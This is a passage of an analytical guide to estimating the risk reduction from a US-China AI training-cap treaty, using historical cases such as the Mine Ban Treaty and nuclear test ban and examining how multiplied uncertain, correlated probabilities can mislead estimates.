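The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, so the product B × A × K × E is zero for it. Yet none of the five major nuclear powers has openly tested a weapon since the treaty opened for signature in 1996. Such restraint by governments that a treaty does not bind belongs in N.

It is much easier to see that a government is holding back than to tell why. The treaty may be the reason, but the government may also lack the means, have nothing to gain, or share the fear that led others to sign. Restraint counts towards N only if it would not have happened if nobody had attempted the treaty.

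### How a treaty can influence outsiders

A treaty can stigmatize an activity, so that a government loses standing abroad for engaging in it even if it never promised to stop. This works only if other governments notice the activity and care about it. According to Chu (2025), international institutions mainly pressure their own community to conform, as NATO does with liberal democracies considering a humanitarian war. A training cap agreed by the United States and China would have a wide audience, since each has partners who want its approval. But other countries might see the cap as an attempt by the two leaders to protect their lead.

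A treaty can also change what governments expect of each other. In the invented game between two racing countries, holding back is the better choice for a country only if the chance that its rival also holds back is above two thirds. If signing a treaty raised that chance from 60% to 70%, both countries would have reason to stop racing even before they were bound to. A rise from 20% to 30% would not give them that reason, because the chance would still be below two thirds.

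Companies in a country outside the treaty may still need foreign customers, investors and staff, who can put pressure on them. That pressure achieves little if other companies can take their place. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual report of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, gives examples that point both ways. Singapore has not joined the mine ban, but its only known producer, a company linked to the government, said in 2015 that it had left the business. South Korea has not joined either, and its last known production was in 2011. But a South Korean firm that opened in 2020 exhibited an artillery-delivered mine in 2024, and the procurement agency plans mass production for 2030–2031.

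Campaigners and legislators can use a treaty's language at home even if their government never joins. They can accuse the government of breaking a recognised rule without first having to argue about where the limit should be. The government can still ignore them, however. The US Campaign to Ban Landmines condemned the US government's decision in November 2024 to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, but the government announced a second transfer less than two weeks after the first.

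### Landmines

The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans antipersonnel mines, but the United States, Russia, China and India have never joined. In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, the political scientist Adam Bower argues that the treaty still created a powerful social standard that changed the behaviour of members and of states outside the treaty, including the United States. E-International Relations' *Review* of the book explains that some outsiders have partly adopted the norm and support an eventual complete ban.

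The production figures partly support this. Sixteen states outside the treaty appear on ICBL-CMC's lists of past and present producers, and four of them (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States) have stopped. Of the other twelve, only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seem to be actively producing or developing mines. The United States, however, came off ICBL-CMC's list of producers in 2014, went back on in 2020 after the first Trump administration lifted the ban on production, and came off again in 2022.

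The change in trade looks larger. The Landmine Monitor, which began in 1999, did not conclusively document any state supplying antipersonnel mines to another until the American transfers of 2024. At least nine states outside the treaty, including China, India and Russia, adopted formal moratoriums on exports. ICBL-CMC attributes this restraint to the campaign against mines and the stigma that the treaty created. But the United States stopped exports in October 1992, five years before the treaty existed. Some of the restraint therefore came from the movement that produced the treaty, and might have continued even if the negotiations had failed.

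The figures for stockpiles are misleading. ICBL-CMC estimated in 1999 that states outside the treaty held about 160 million antipersonnel mines, and now thinks the total may be below 50 million. The 1999 estimate included 110 million mines in China, but China said in 2014 that it had fewer than five million. That change accounts for roughly 95% of the fall, and nobody outside China knows how much of it came from destroying mines.

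The Mine Ban Treaty has done least to stop states outside it from using mines in war. Myanmar's armed forces have laid mines every year since at least 1999, and Russia has laid them extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Most other states outside the treaty have not laid mines in that time, but few of them have fought a major war.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Because all five were parties, their departure is mainly evidence about L, the chance that a treaty lasts, but it also shows how little stigma can matter to a government that feels threatened. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces had advised against leaving because they had more effective modern weapons, and in December 2024 the commander of Estonia's forces saw no current need to leave. By March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and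 Poland were recommending withdrawal, citing the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus.

*Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Rising, 2026) reports that 162 countries remain bound by the treaty banning land mines. One of them, Ukraine, has used mines and declared that it is suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension.

The norm against mines has held best where mines were least useful. A norm against large training runs would likewise be weakest in an intense race, which is also when unrestrained training is most dangerous. Estimators should therefore assume the least restraint in the scenarios that contribute most to baseline risk.

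### Nuclear tests

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 2,056 nuclear tests since 1945. Only ten came after the test ban treaty opened for signature in September 1996, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have never signed it. The average fell from about forty tests a year to one every three years.

Most of that fall came too early for the treaty to explain it. There were 28 tests in 1989, eight in 1992 and one in 1993, while negotiations began only in 1994. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, as the Cold War ended. How much credit the treaty deserves depends on how many tests there would have been without it:

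| Assumed rate without the treaty | Tests expected in 30 years | Tests avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 28 a year, as in 1989 | 840 | 830 |
| 3.25 a year, the average for 1993–1996 | 98 | 88 |
| One every three years, as actually happened | 10 | 0 |

The middle row is the most useful starting point, but it may still overstate the treaty's effect. France and China carried out all thirteen tests between 1993 and 1996, and they may have tested more often in those years because they knew a ban was coming.

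Self-interest is another explanation for restraint. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists expect other countries to follow if the United States resumes full tests, and that testing would let those countries catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests and China 45, so a world without testing preserves an American advantage. That explains American restraint better than Chinese restraint. China had tested far less but still made its last acknowledged test two months before it signed the treaty, so the treaty probably explains more of China's restraint.

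Without inspections, suspicions of cheating can also undermine restraint. *The CTBT at 30* (Kimball 2026) describes new American accusations that China and Russia have carried out very small nuclear tests. The US alleges that one took place at China's Lop Nur site in June 2020, but the seismic data are inconclusive, and nobody has the right to inspect the site while the treaty is not in force. Trump has responded by threatening to resume American testing "on an equal basis". Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and supports the treaty, expects that renewed American testing would lead other countries to test too.

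### The nuclear ban and the nuclear taboo

The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons has had no visible effect on the states that own them. None has joined or given up its weapons. If the treaty influences these states at all, it probably does so through voters and investors.

A treaty cannot reliably influence states outside it through their voters, because a government can campaign against a treaty it dislikes. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested how well this works in the United States, where the government has tried to discredit the nuclear ban treaty since 2017. In their survey experiment with 1,219 Americans, official criticism increased opposition to the treaty, especially when the criticism concerned security or the treaty's design, but had little effect on people's existing dislike of nuclear arms. Daarstad,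 Park and Balogh reproduced the main result using the original data.

Many funds could sell their shares in companies that build nuclear weapons without reducing the number of warheads, because governments buy the weapons and can pay for them from taxes. An estimator should measure changes in the restricted activity itself, since the number of investors who sell is weak evidence of whether that activity has changed.

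The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has made the best-known case that a norm can restrain the most powerful states. She argues that a "nuclear taboo" developed after 1945, and that deterrence alone cannot explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against enemies who had none. If she is right, stigma can restrain a government that has accepted no legal ban. But the taboo developed long before the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, so a strong norm may not need a treaty.

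Survey experiments have raised doubts about how strong the norm against using nuclear weapons is. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* summarises one that concluded there is a tradition of non-use rather than a taboo. The difference matters because a taboo should hold even when using the weapon would be advantageous, whereas a tradition may end once circumstances change. Respondents were more likely to support a nuclear attack if the president made the decision than if they made it themselves.

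Other results are more favourable to Tannenwald. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes an experiment by David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin, who asked Americans to judge military strikes. Respondents preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians, even if those strikes were less likely to succeed. The type of weapon still mattered when casualties and effectiveness were the same. None of these surveys can show what a president would do in a war, and Tannenwald's argument is mainly about leaders.

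### What would carry over to AI

Stigma is likely to be much weaker for AI training runs above the cap than for landmines or nuclear tests. Landmines leave victims who can describe what happened to them, and sensors around the world detect all but the smallest nuclear explosions. A training run above the cap would injure nobody at the time, would look much like legal computing from outside, and could be very profitable.

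Stigma might attach more easily to a kind of AI than to a number of operations. Allison and his co-authors found that people judge weapons partly by category, and "AI that humans cannot control" is more clearly a category than "AI trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP". However, governments could condemn uncontrollable AI and still train above the cap by insisting that their own systems were controllable.

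Changed expectations could matter more, but only if governments could see that the others were holding back. Unlike the test ban, a cap that both governments had signed but not ratified would have no working monitoring network unless they built one early. Without one, an accusation like the one about Lop Nur would be even harder to settle and could be enough to restart the race.

AI companies may be easier to influence than arms makers because they need large amounts of outside capital, chips from very few suppliers, and scarce researchers. A lender that expected a cap might refuse to finance a cluster whose main purpose would soon be illegal. Other lenders would probably finance it if the returns were high enough, but researchers are harder to replace. The employees who signed the 2026 petition for the government to have the power to slow AI development could demand that their companies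 follow a treaty's limits, even if their government had not ratified it.

A disaster with identifiable victims would strengthen all these pressures. In the experiment that World BEYOND War summarises, learning about the specific harm nuclear weapons cause made Americans less willing to support their use. But much of the restraint after an AI disaster would happen without a treaty.

### Entering N without counting it twice

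To find the treaty's effect on outsiders, the estimator has to ask what they would have done without it. Suppose ten countries outside the cap could train above 10²⁴ FLOP and only two do so. It would be wrong to credit the cap with restraining the other eight if six of them would have held back anyway. It changed the behaviour of two. (These numbers are invented.)

Each effect then has to go in one place only:

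| Who holds back | When | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | While the cap binds them | K |
| Other countries | While the cap holds | E |
| The United States and China | After signing, if the cap never takes effect | N |
| Any country | After the cap collapses, or after talks fail | N |

If stigma makes the US or China less willing to cheat, the estimator should lower v, which is part of K. The event tree for compliance should also include cases where the treaty partly restrains a violator. For example, a government that would have openly trained a model using 10²⁹ FLOP may, because of the cap, secretly train one using 10²⁵.

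The starting value of 0.31 for E already includes all the restraint of countries outside the treaty while the cap holds. An estimator could instead lower E to allow for some of these countries going ahead, and add any restraint the treaty causes to N. Adding it to N without lowering E would count the restraint twice.

A cap that enters into force in 2031, too late for the 2029 deadline, also falls outside the chain. Its benefit would come mainly from legal limits and inspections, so repeating the whole estimate with a later deadline is better than including that benefit in N.

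What remains can be added up over the possible futures:

N = B × (p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + …)

Here p is the chance of each future and n is the share of baseline risk that these outside effects remove in it. The earlier values for s, e and K give the chances of all futures in which the governments sign. The 10% chance of serious but unsuccessful negotiations is a judgement, as are the values of n:

| Future | p | n | p × n |
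|---|---|---|---|
| Cap takes effect and holds | 0.6% | 0 (already in E) | 0 |
| Cap takes effect, then fails | 0.8% | 1% | 0.008% |
| Both sign, but the cap misses the deadline | 2.6% | 1.25% | 0.03% |
| Serious negotiations, no signature | 10% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| No serious negotiations | 86% | 0 | 0 |

The 1.25% is the product of three guesses: there is a 25% chance that both governments hold back for a few years after signing, half of that restraint would have happened without the signature, and such a pause removes 10% of the baseline risk. The 25% is lower than the test ban might suggest. The ban's major signatories have held back for thirty years, but they had much less to gain from further tests than AI companies have from larger models.

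The total is about 0.06% of baseline risk. If B were 10%, N would be 0.006 percentage points. Estimates from zero to 0.3% of baseline risk are defensible, but the upper end is plausible only if a signature alone would restrain both countries for much of the decade.

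## Counting the ways an agreement could raise risk

In the product B × A × K × E, a failed treaty leaves the world as dangerous as it would have been without one. But a treaty could also make the world more dangerous if it collapsed into a faster race than the one it replaced, or led to a war over a suspected violation. The last term in the formula, H, subtracts this added risk.

H can reverse the sign of an estimate. Suppose an agreement has a 30% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, a 20% chance of adding 7 points, and a 50% chance of changing nothing (all invented). Then the expected change is

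0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 7 = 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2

The agreement is more likely to help than to harm, yet on average it raises the risk by 0.2 points. Assuming that failures do no harm would change the estimate to a 1.2-point reduction.

Estimating H means listing the ways the treaty could turn out, estimating the risk in each, and counting only the excess over baseline risk. For example, if a third country builds the system that the United States and China gave up, and is just as careful as they would have been, the treaty has not reduced risk and E should be lower. If the third country is less careful, the added risk counts toward H.

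### Collapse after a build-up

In a July 2026 critique of Plan A, Tom Davidson of Forethought made the most detailed case that a deal could backfire. The plan pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets the world's stock of chips keep growing, which Davidson compares to piling up dry tinder near a fire.

The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, with a hundred times more compute, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040, with ten thousand times more.

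Unused algorithms would accumulate as well. Under Plan A, companies publish their research and an international consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could use all the banned methods at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to start one first for fear that another would.

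These speeds are probably too high. A commenter on Forethought's post pointed out that some research steps take time no matter how many chips are available. If an experiment takes a week, nobody can learn from it sooner. But even an explosion lasting a few months could be too fast for governments to control.

Davidson gives no probability that the deal will break down. He does explain when a breakdown would matter most: a faster explosion adds little danger if the default path is already almost certain to end in extinction, but it could add a lot if the default risk is low. Two invented cases show the difference, using the roughly 50% chance of breakdown or serious decline that one of Plan A's authors gives for the first ten years:

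| | High baseline risk | Low baseline risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a deal | 90% | 10% |
| Risk if the deal holds | 20% | 2% |
| Risk if the deal collapses | 99% | 40% |
| Expected risk with a 50% chance of collapse | 59.5% | 21% |
| Effect of the deal | 30.5 points lower | 11 points higher |
| Chance of collapse at which the deal stops helping | 89% | 21% |

Two people can therefore agree on how likely the deal is to collapse and still disagree about whether to sign it.

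*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls Davidson's criticism constructive. The plan's main answer to the problem is to make the build-up reversible. According to 80,000 Hours, each country would hold kill switches for its rival's new chips and would destroy those chips if the deal broke down. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival to keep running.

Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation, which in nuclear deterrence stops a country from attacking first, would here stop it from punishing a violation, because a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own. China would have an extra reason to hesitate, because under Plan A it would have 20% of the world's compute in 2040 to the United States' 35%, but only 8% of the stored reserves to the United States' 80%. The two governments would also have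 to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, which Davidson thinks would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then be disastrous.

Davidson leans towards limiting chips instead and letting software advance slowly. Governments could allow more chips later, but would struggle to persuade people to give up chips they had come to rely on. The AI Futures Project chose the opposite because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to covert projects. It is still interested in a version of Plan A that mainly limits compute, which it thinks might be easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues considered having governments go further and decommission existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the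 agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to keep the chips, partly to make their draft politically viable. Limits on chips would lower H, but probably also s, the chance that governments sign.

Gan's model suggests that a build-up is not necessarily harmful overall. Chips also keep accumulating during a pause in this model, but a one-year joint pause still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27% because safety research continues. This result assumes that the pause ends on schedule and that the danger ends when the first country finishes development. The model adds danger for each month that a system is in use and for each step to a more capable one. Faster development adds danger only by leaving less time for safety research, whereas Davidson's argument depends on speed also leaving people too little time to react.

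Even a planned end to an agreement can cause a surge in AI development. Finke warns that developers who expect governments not to renew a fixed-term agreement can spend its last months preparing to speed up.

The training cap in the running example does not restrict chips or research, so both would accumulate. Most of the chips would exist even without the cap. The cap would make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous mainly by delaying the fastest stage of AI development until there were more chips, but the same delay would give safety researchers more time.

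### Development that moves elsewhere

A restriction can also shift development to people who take fewer precautions. Gan simulates a leading country that restricts itself while a follower, which builds up safety knowledge half as fast, keeps racing:

| Rule the leader adopts | Global chance of catastrophe | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% |
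| Ceiling on risk per month | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Researchers may use only older models | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

All three rules make the leader's own AI less dangerous and the follower's more dangerous. The ceiling and the rule about older models raise total risk because they slow the leader late in development, when each month is most dangerous, and let the follower nearly catch up. The third rule, fixed shares of compute, spreads the delay over the whole period. The inputs are illustrative, but the results show that restraint by the safer developer can raise total risk.

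Under a US-China cap, the two countries would be the leader and everyone else the follower. The rest of the world has much less compute, holding 12% of the total before the deal in Davidson's account of Plan A. Scher and colleagues also expect a coalition led by Washington and Beijing to attract nearly every other state and suppress the remaining projects. The training cap in the example has no measures to bring in other states or suppress projects there, so companies could move abroad.

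Displacement can also cause an agreement to collapse. Finke thinks a likely reason for leaving is that a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of overtaking the members. He recommends a notice period of only four months for withdrawal, because no one has built a frontier data centre faster than that.

Secret projects inside the two countries are a related danger. They would have no outside auditors, and officials who cannot admit that a project exists cannot openly warn people about an accident, as the Soviet anthrax leak showed. But a hidden project would have fewer chips than an open one and would probably advance more slowly. In K, successful cheating already means a return to baseline risk, so H should include only the extra danger from secrecy. This extra danger is probably very small for a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would produce a familiar kind of model.

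### Conflict over enforcement

If sanctions fail, the draft by Scher and colleagues lets countries use "other means at their disposal" to stop someone from building superintelligence, which could include sabotaging or bombing data centres. Attacking a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war the treaty was meant to make less likely.

Ambiguous evidence of a violation might lead a government to attack a country that had complied, or to hesitate until it was too late. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* points out that nuclear deterrence relies on radar that can detect a missile launch, whereas a panel of experts who often disagree would have to judge whether someone had violated an AI deal.

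The risk of a catastrophic war while the cap is in force is roughly

v × d × P(attack | discovery) × P(catastrophic war | attack)

With v = 0.3 and d = 0.57 from earlier, and an invented value of 5% for each of the last two probabilities, this comes to about 0.04 percentage points. If baseline risk were 10%, a cap in force would remove 10 × 0.46 × 0.31, or about 1.4 points, so the risk of war would barely matter. The table shows what happens if governments become ten times as likely to attack, assuming this raises r, the chance that a response works, from 0.4 to 0.7.

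| | v | Risk removed by the cap | Risk of war added | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks unlikely | 0.3 | 1.4 points | 0.04 points | 1.4 points |
| Attacks likely, same amount of cheating | 0.3 | 1.5 points | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Attacks likely, threat deters most cheating | 0.1 | 1.7 points | 0.1 points | 1.6 points |

With these numbers, a readiness to attack is worth having only if it stops governments from cheating in the first place.

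Baseline risk already includes war. Scher and colleagues worry that advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and give countries a reason to strike first, and rivals might sabotage each other's AI projects even without a treaty. H should therefore include only the wars that the treaty would add. The definition of catastrophe also has to cover these wars. The definition used for the training cap does, because a war over a data centre would not have happened without AI.

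### False confidence and lost political will

A weak treaty can make a problem look solved. The Limited Test Ban of 1963 ended most of the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public, but testing continued underground. A comprehensive ban did not open for signature for 33 more years. The comprehensive ban might not have come sooner without the earlier treaty, because the dispute over inspections would have remained.

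Politicians could use a training cap as a reason to reject limits on research or on the use of existing models. Companies might also abandon voluntary commitments if they came to see the legal limit as all that anyone could ask of them. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses new commitments of this kind from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

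A stronger treaty could also create false confidence. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks people working with AI systems on safety under Plan A would probably reach wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be to back away from superintelligence, but people would be unlikely to listen. Soares still thinks trying the plan could produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down.

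Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, is more optimistic and argues in the same post that incomplete or badly executed versions of the plan would still help and could lead to better ones. The history of nuclear inspections supports him, since each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one.

A weak treaty could block a stronger measure or lead to one, and an estimator should consider both possibilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the weak treaty blocks a measure that would have removed a fifth of baseline risk, and a 15% chance that it leads to such a measure (both probabilities are invented). The chance of blocking adds 2% of baseline risk to H, and the chance of leading to the measure adds 3% to N, so the weak treaty helps on balance in this example.

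Failed attempts can also use up political will. If the Senate rejected a training cap, as it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, supporters of a better agreement might have to wait years for another chance.

### Costs that are not added risk

Some of the most common objections to a treaty do not belong in H, because H covers only the stated catastrophe.

| Cost | Where it belongs |
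|---|---|
| Medical advances and economic growth that come later | Cost-benefit account |
| Losses to industry and financial markets | Cost-benefit account |
| Secrets that inspectors learn | Cost-benefit account, unless they make war more likely |
| Defences against AI-assisted attacks that come later | H |
| Concentration of power | Separate estimate, unless it leads to the stated catastrophe |

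The first harm could be very large. A treaty that reduced the risk of catastrophe only very slightly and delayed cures for major diseases by ten years might not be worth signing. But subtracting the deaths caused by that delay from a change in probability would mix different units, and readers couldn't tell whether the treaty makes a catastrophe less likely.

It is harder to say whether an agreement would raise or lower the risk of concentrated power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse centralised data centres, monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They think the current path is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project also expects the race to put a tiny group in charge. Davidson worries instead that Plan A would give China much of the compute and algorithms it now lacks.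 China would then be more likely to win a race if the deal collapsed, and he thinks a Chinese win would probably produce a global dictator. Even so, he expects the plan to reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance.

Someone who considers permanent dictatorship about as bad as the stated catastrophe should estimate its probability separately, with and without the treaty.

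### A starting value for H

H can be added up over the same futures as N:

H = B × (p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …)

As before, p is the chance of each future, and h is the risk the treaty adds in that future, as a share of baseline risk. All the values of h are judgements.

| Future | p | h | p × h | Main source of added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap takes effect and holds | 0.6% | 2% | 0.01% | Less careful outsiders, conflict |
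| Cap takes effect, then fails | 0.8% | 5% | 0.04% | A faster race |
| Both sign, but the cap misses the deadline | 2.6% | 1% | 0.03% | Companies rush their largest runs |
| Serious negotiations, no signature | 10% | 0.2% | 0.02% | Lost political will, worse relations |
| No serious negotiations | 86% | 0 | 0 | – |

The 5% for a failed cap reflects a one in five chance that the renewed race is a quarter more dangerous than the race without a treaty. If the cap lasts several years before it fails, AI may also have become safer in that time. An event tree should count that benefit as well as the harm.

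The total is about 0.1% of baseline risk, or 0.01 percentage points if B is 10%. Estimates from 0.02% to 0.4% are defensible. With the starting values for the other factors, the cap would do more harm than good if the total were near the top of that range.

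## Multiplying uncertain and connected factors

The formula for expected risk reduction multiplies four estimates, B, A, K and E. All of them are uncertain, and several depend on the same causes. An estimator can choose a reasonable number for each one and still get an answer several times too low or too high.

### Why products shrink

A product of probabilities gets smaller with every link:

| Each link | Product of five links | Product of ten links |
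|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

This shrinkage is often correct. If a treaty needs five things to go right, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the treaty will fail about two times in three. The product of several probabilities can never be higher than the lowest of them, so four probabilities of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give about 0.07. People tend to expect a higher result. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay on uncertainty in forecasts of AI catastrophe, Bates notes that when most of the probabilities are high and one is low, it feels as though the product should be somewhere in the middle.

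The shrinkage is an error when it comes from how the estimator divided the question. Suppose the true chance that a treaty is adopted is 0.4. Someone who splits adoption into two equally likely steps should give each about 0.63, while five such steps should get about 0.83 each. Many people would find five estimates of 0.83 overconfident and write 0.7 instead, which lowers the estimated chance of adoption to 0.17 even though only the number of steps has changed.

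### What uncertainty does to a product

Suppose an estimator thinks that ratification has a chance of either 0.1 or 0.9, with both equally likely, and thinks the same about compliance. If the two links are unconnected, their product is 0.81 a quarter of the time, 0.09 half of the time and 0.01 a quarter of the time. The average is

0.25 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.25

which is what we get by multiplying the two averages, 0.5 × 0.5. Uncertainty about unconnected links therefore does not lower the expected value. It does lower the median, the value that the product is as likely to exceed as to fall short of, which is only 0.09 here. A high value for one link cannot make up for a low value of the other, so most combinations come out below the average and a few come out far above it.

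*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses the same effect to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. In its simplest example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star, and each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When Sandberg and colleagues let the factors vary over their whole range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but the median is about nine.

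Sandberg and colleagues then examined the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy as a product of seven factors. Scientists had published dozens of estimates, nearly always with a single number for each factor. The researchers picked one published value for each factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The mean result was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100. The result was below one in 30% of cases.

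The expected risk reduction from a treaty depends only on the average of the product, so if the links are unconnected, multiplying their averages gives exactly the right answer. Single numbers give a badly wrong answer for the chance of an empty galaxy because that chance depends on how often the product is extremely low.

Bates applied the random-combination method to AI risk. Forty-two people gave probabilities for six steps leading to a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then combined answers from different people at random 5,000 times and reported a headline risk of 1.6%. That figure is easy to misread because it is a geometric mean, which gives very low results much more weight than an ordinary average does. In the example of ratification and compliance, the geometric mean is 0.09. But on average, 25 out of a hundred such treaties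 would be both ratified and kept, so 0.25 is the number to use in deciding whether a treaty is worth the effort.

The median and the spread are still worth reporting. Bates found that about half of the combinations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more, and argued that these two kinds of world need different policies. A treaty with an average effect of 1 percentage point might likewise be likely to do almost nothing, with a small chance of a large effect.

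The spread of the product depends heavily on whether the links are wrong in the same direction. Suppose there are five links, and the true value of each could plausibly be half or double the best estimate. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. A central estimate of 1% would then have a range of 0.2–4.7%. If all five errors go the same way, the factor is 2⁵, or 32, and the range is 0.03–32%.

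Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplied six conditional probabilities to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and got about 5%. The result was about 1% when he set all six to the low end of what he found plausible, and about 40% when he set them all to the high end. Sampling each one separately narrowed the range somewhat, but he warned that this missed some of the correlations between them.

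### When links share a cause

Connections between links also change the average. In the example of ratification and compliance, suppose that both links are 0.9 or both are 0.1, because the same attitude in government decides them. Their product is then 0.81 or 0.01, and the average rises from 0.25 to 0.41. If one link is always high when the other is low, the product is always 0.09. For any two links X and Y,

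average of X × Y = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the links tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. It is 0.16 in the first case and −0.16 in the second.

For an AI treaty, the most important shared cause is probably political will. Governments that badly want a restriction are more likely to sign it, to ratify it and to keep to it. These figures are invented:

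| Political will | Chance | Sign | In force, if signed | Comply, if in force | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.432 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.008 |
| Weighted average | | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.093 |

The true chance that the treaty passes all three steps is 0.2 × 0.432 + 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.093. Someone who multiplied the three averages would get 0.16 × 0.50 × 0.48 = 0.038, less than half the true chance.

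The mistake is in the weights. The average of 0.50 for entry into force gives low political will a weight of 80%, its share of all futures. But governments with little will rarely sign, so they account for only a quarter of the futures in which there is a signed treaty to ratify. Once the treaty is in force, they account for 13%. With these weights, the links are:

- 0.16 for signature
- 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.775 for entry into force, given signature
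- 0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 0.4 = 0.748 for compliance, given entry into force

Their product is 0.093, which is the true figure. An estimator who conditions properly therefore doesn't need to correct for political will afterwards, and doing so would count it twice.

Estimates taken from past cases are often already conditional. For example, the starting value for e is conditional on a treaty being signed, because it comes from signed treaties. A judgement based on senators' current views on AI would not be conditional on signing.

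### When success at one link makes another harder

The opposite problem arises when an estimator has not decided which treaty to estimate. Suppose negotiators are equally likely to propose a shallow treaty or a deep one (again with invented figures):

| Treaty | Adoption | Share of risk removed, if adopted | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Deep | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
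| Average | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.025 |

Either treaty would remove an expected 2.5% of the risk. Multiplying the average chance of adoption by the average effect gives 0.275 × 0.275 = 0.076, which is about three times too high because it describes a treaty that is fairly easy to adopt and fairly effective, and neither proposal is both. The correct calculation uses the average effect of adopted treaties. Ten out of eleven of those would be shallow, so their average effect is only 0.091, and 0.275 × 0.091 = 0.025.

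This error makes treaties look better than they are, and it is easy to make when different people supply the numbers. A diplomat might estimate the chance of adoption with a modest agreement in mind, while an engineer estimates effectiveness for a strict one. Stricter inspections, too, raise the chance of detecting violations but may put governments off signing. The safest remedy is to settle the treaty's text before estimating anything, as the running example does with its training cap, and to estimate every factor again for a looser or stricter version.

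### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him about a 50% chance at each. By March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him about 74%.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this forecast to illustrate three mistakes. First, people fail to condition on the earlier stages. Silver was probably imagining how the Trump of 2015 would do in the later contests, when he should have imagined a candidate who had already surprised everyone four times. Second, people overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will make almost anything look unlikely. The market price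 implied chances of roughly 90% and 80% at the two remaining stages, and Yudkowsky points out that those figures would have sounded very overconfident without a market behind them.

He thinks that conditioning is hard even for people who know they should do it, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one. In the political-will example, a signature should raise the chance of high will from 20% to 75%, but an estimator who only imagines the signature might raise it to just 40%.

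Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is more cautious and calls the fallacy "purported". It accepts that a low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable. The clearer error was to think that if Trump passed four stages, he would still have at best an even chance at each remaining one. One stage also turned out to be unnecessary, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention.

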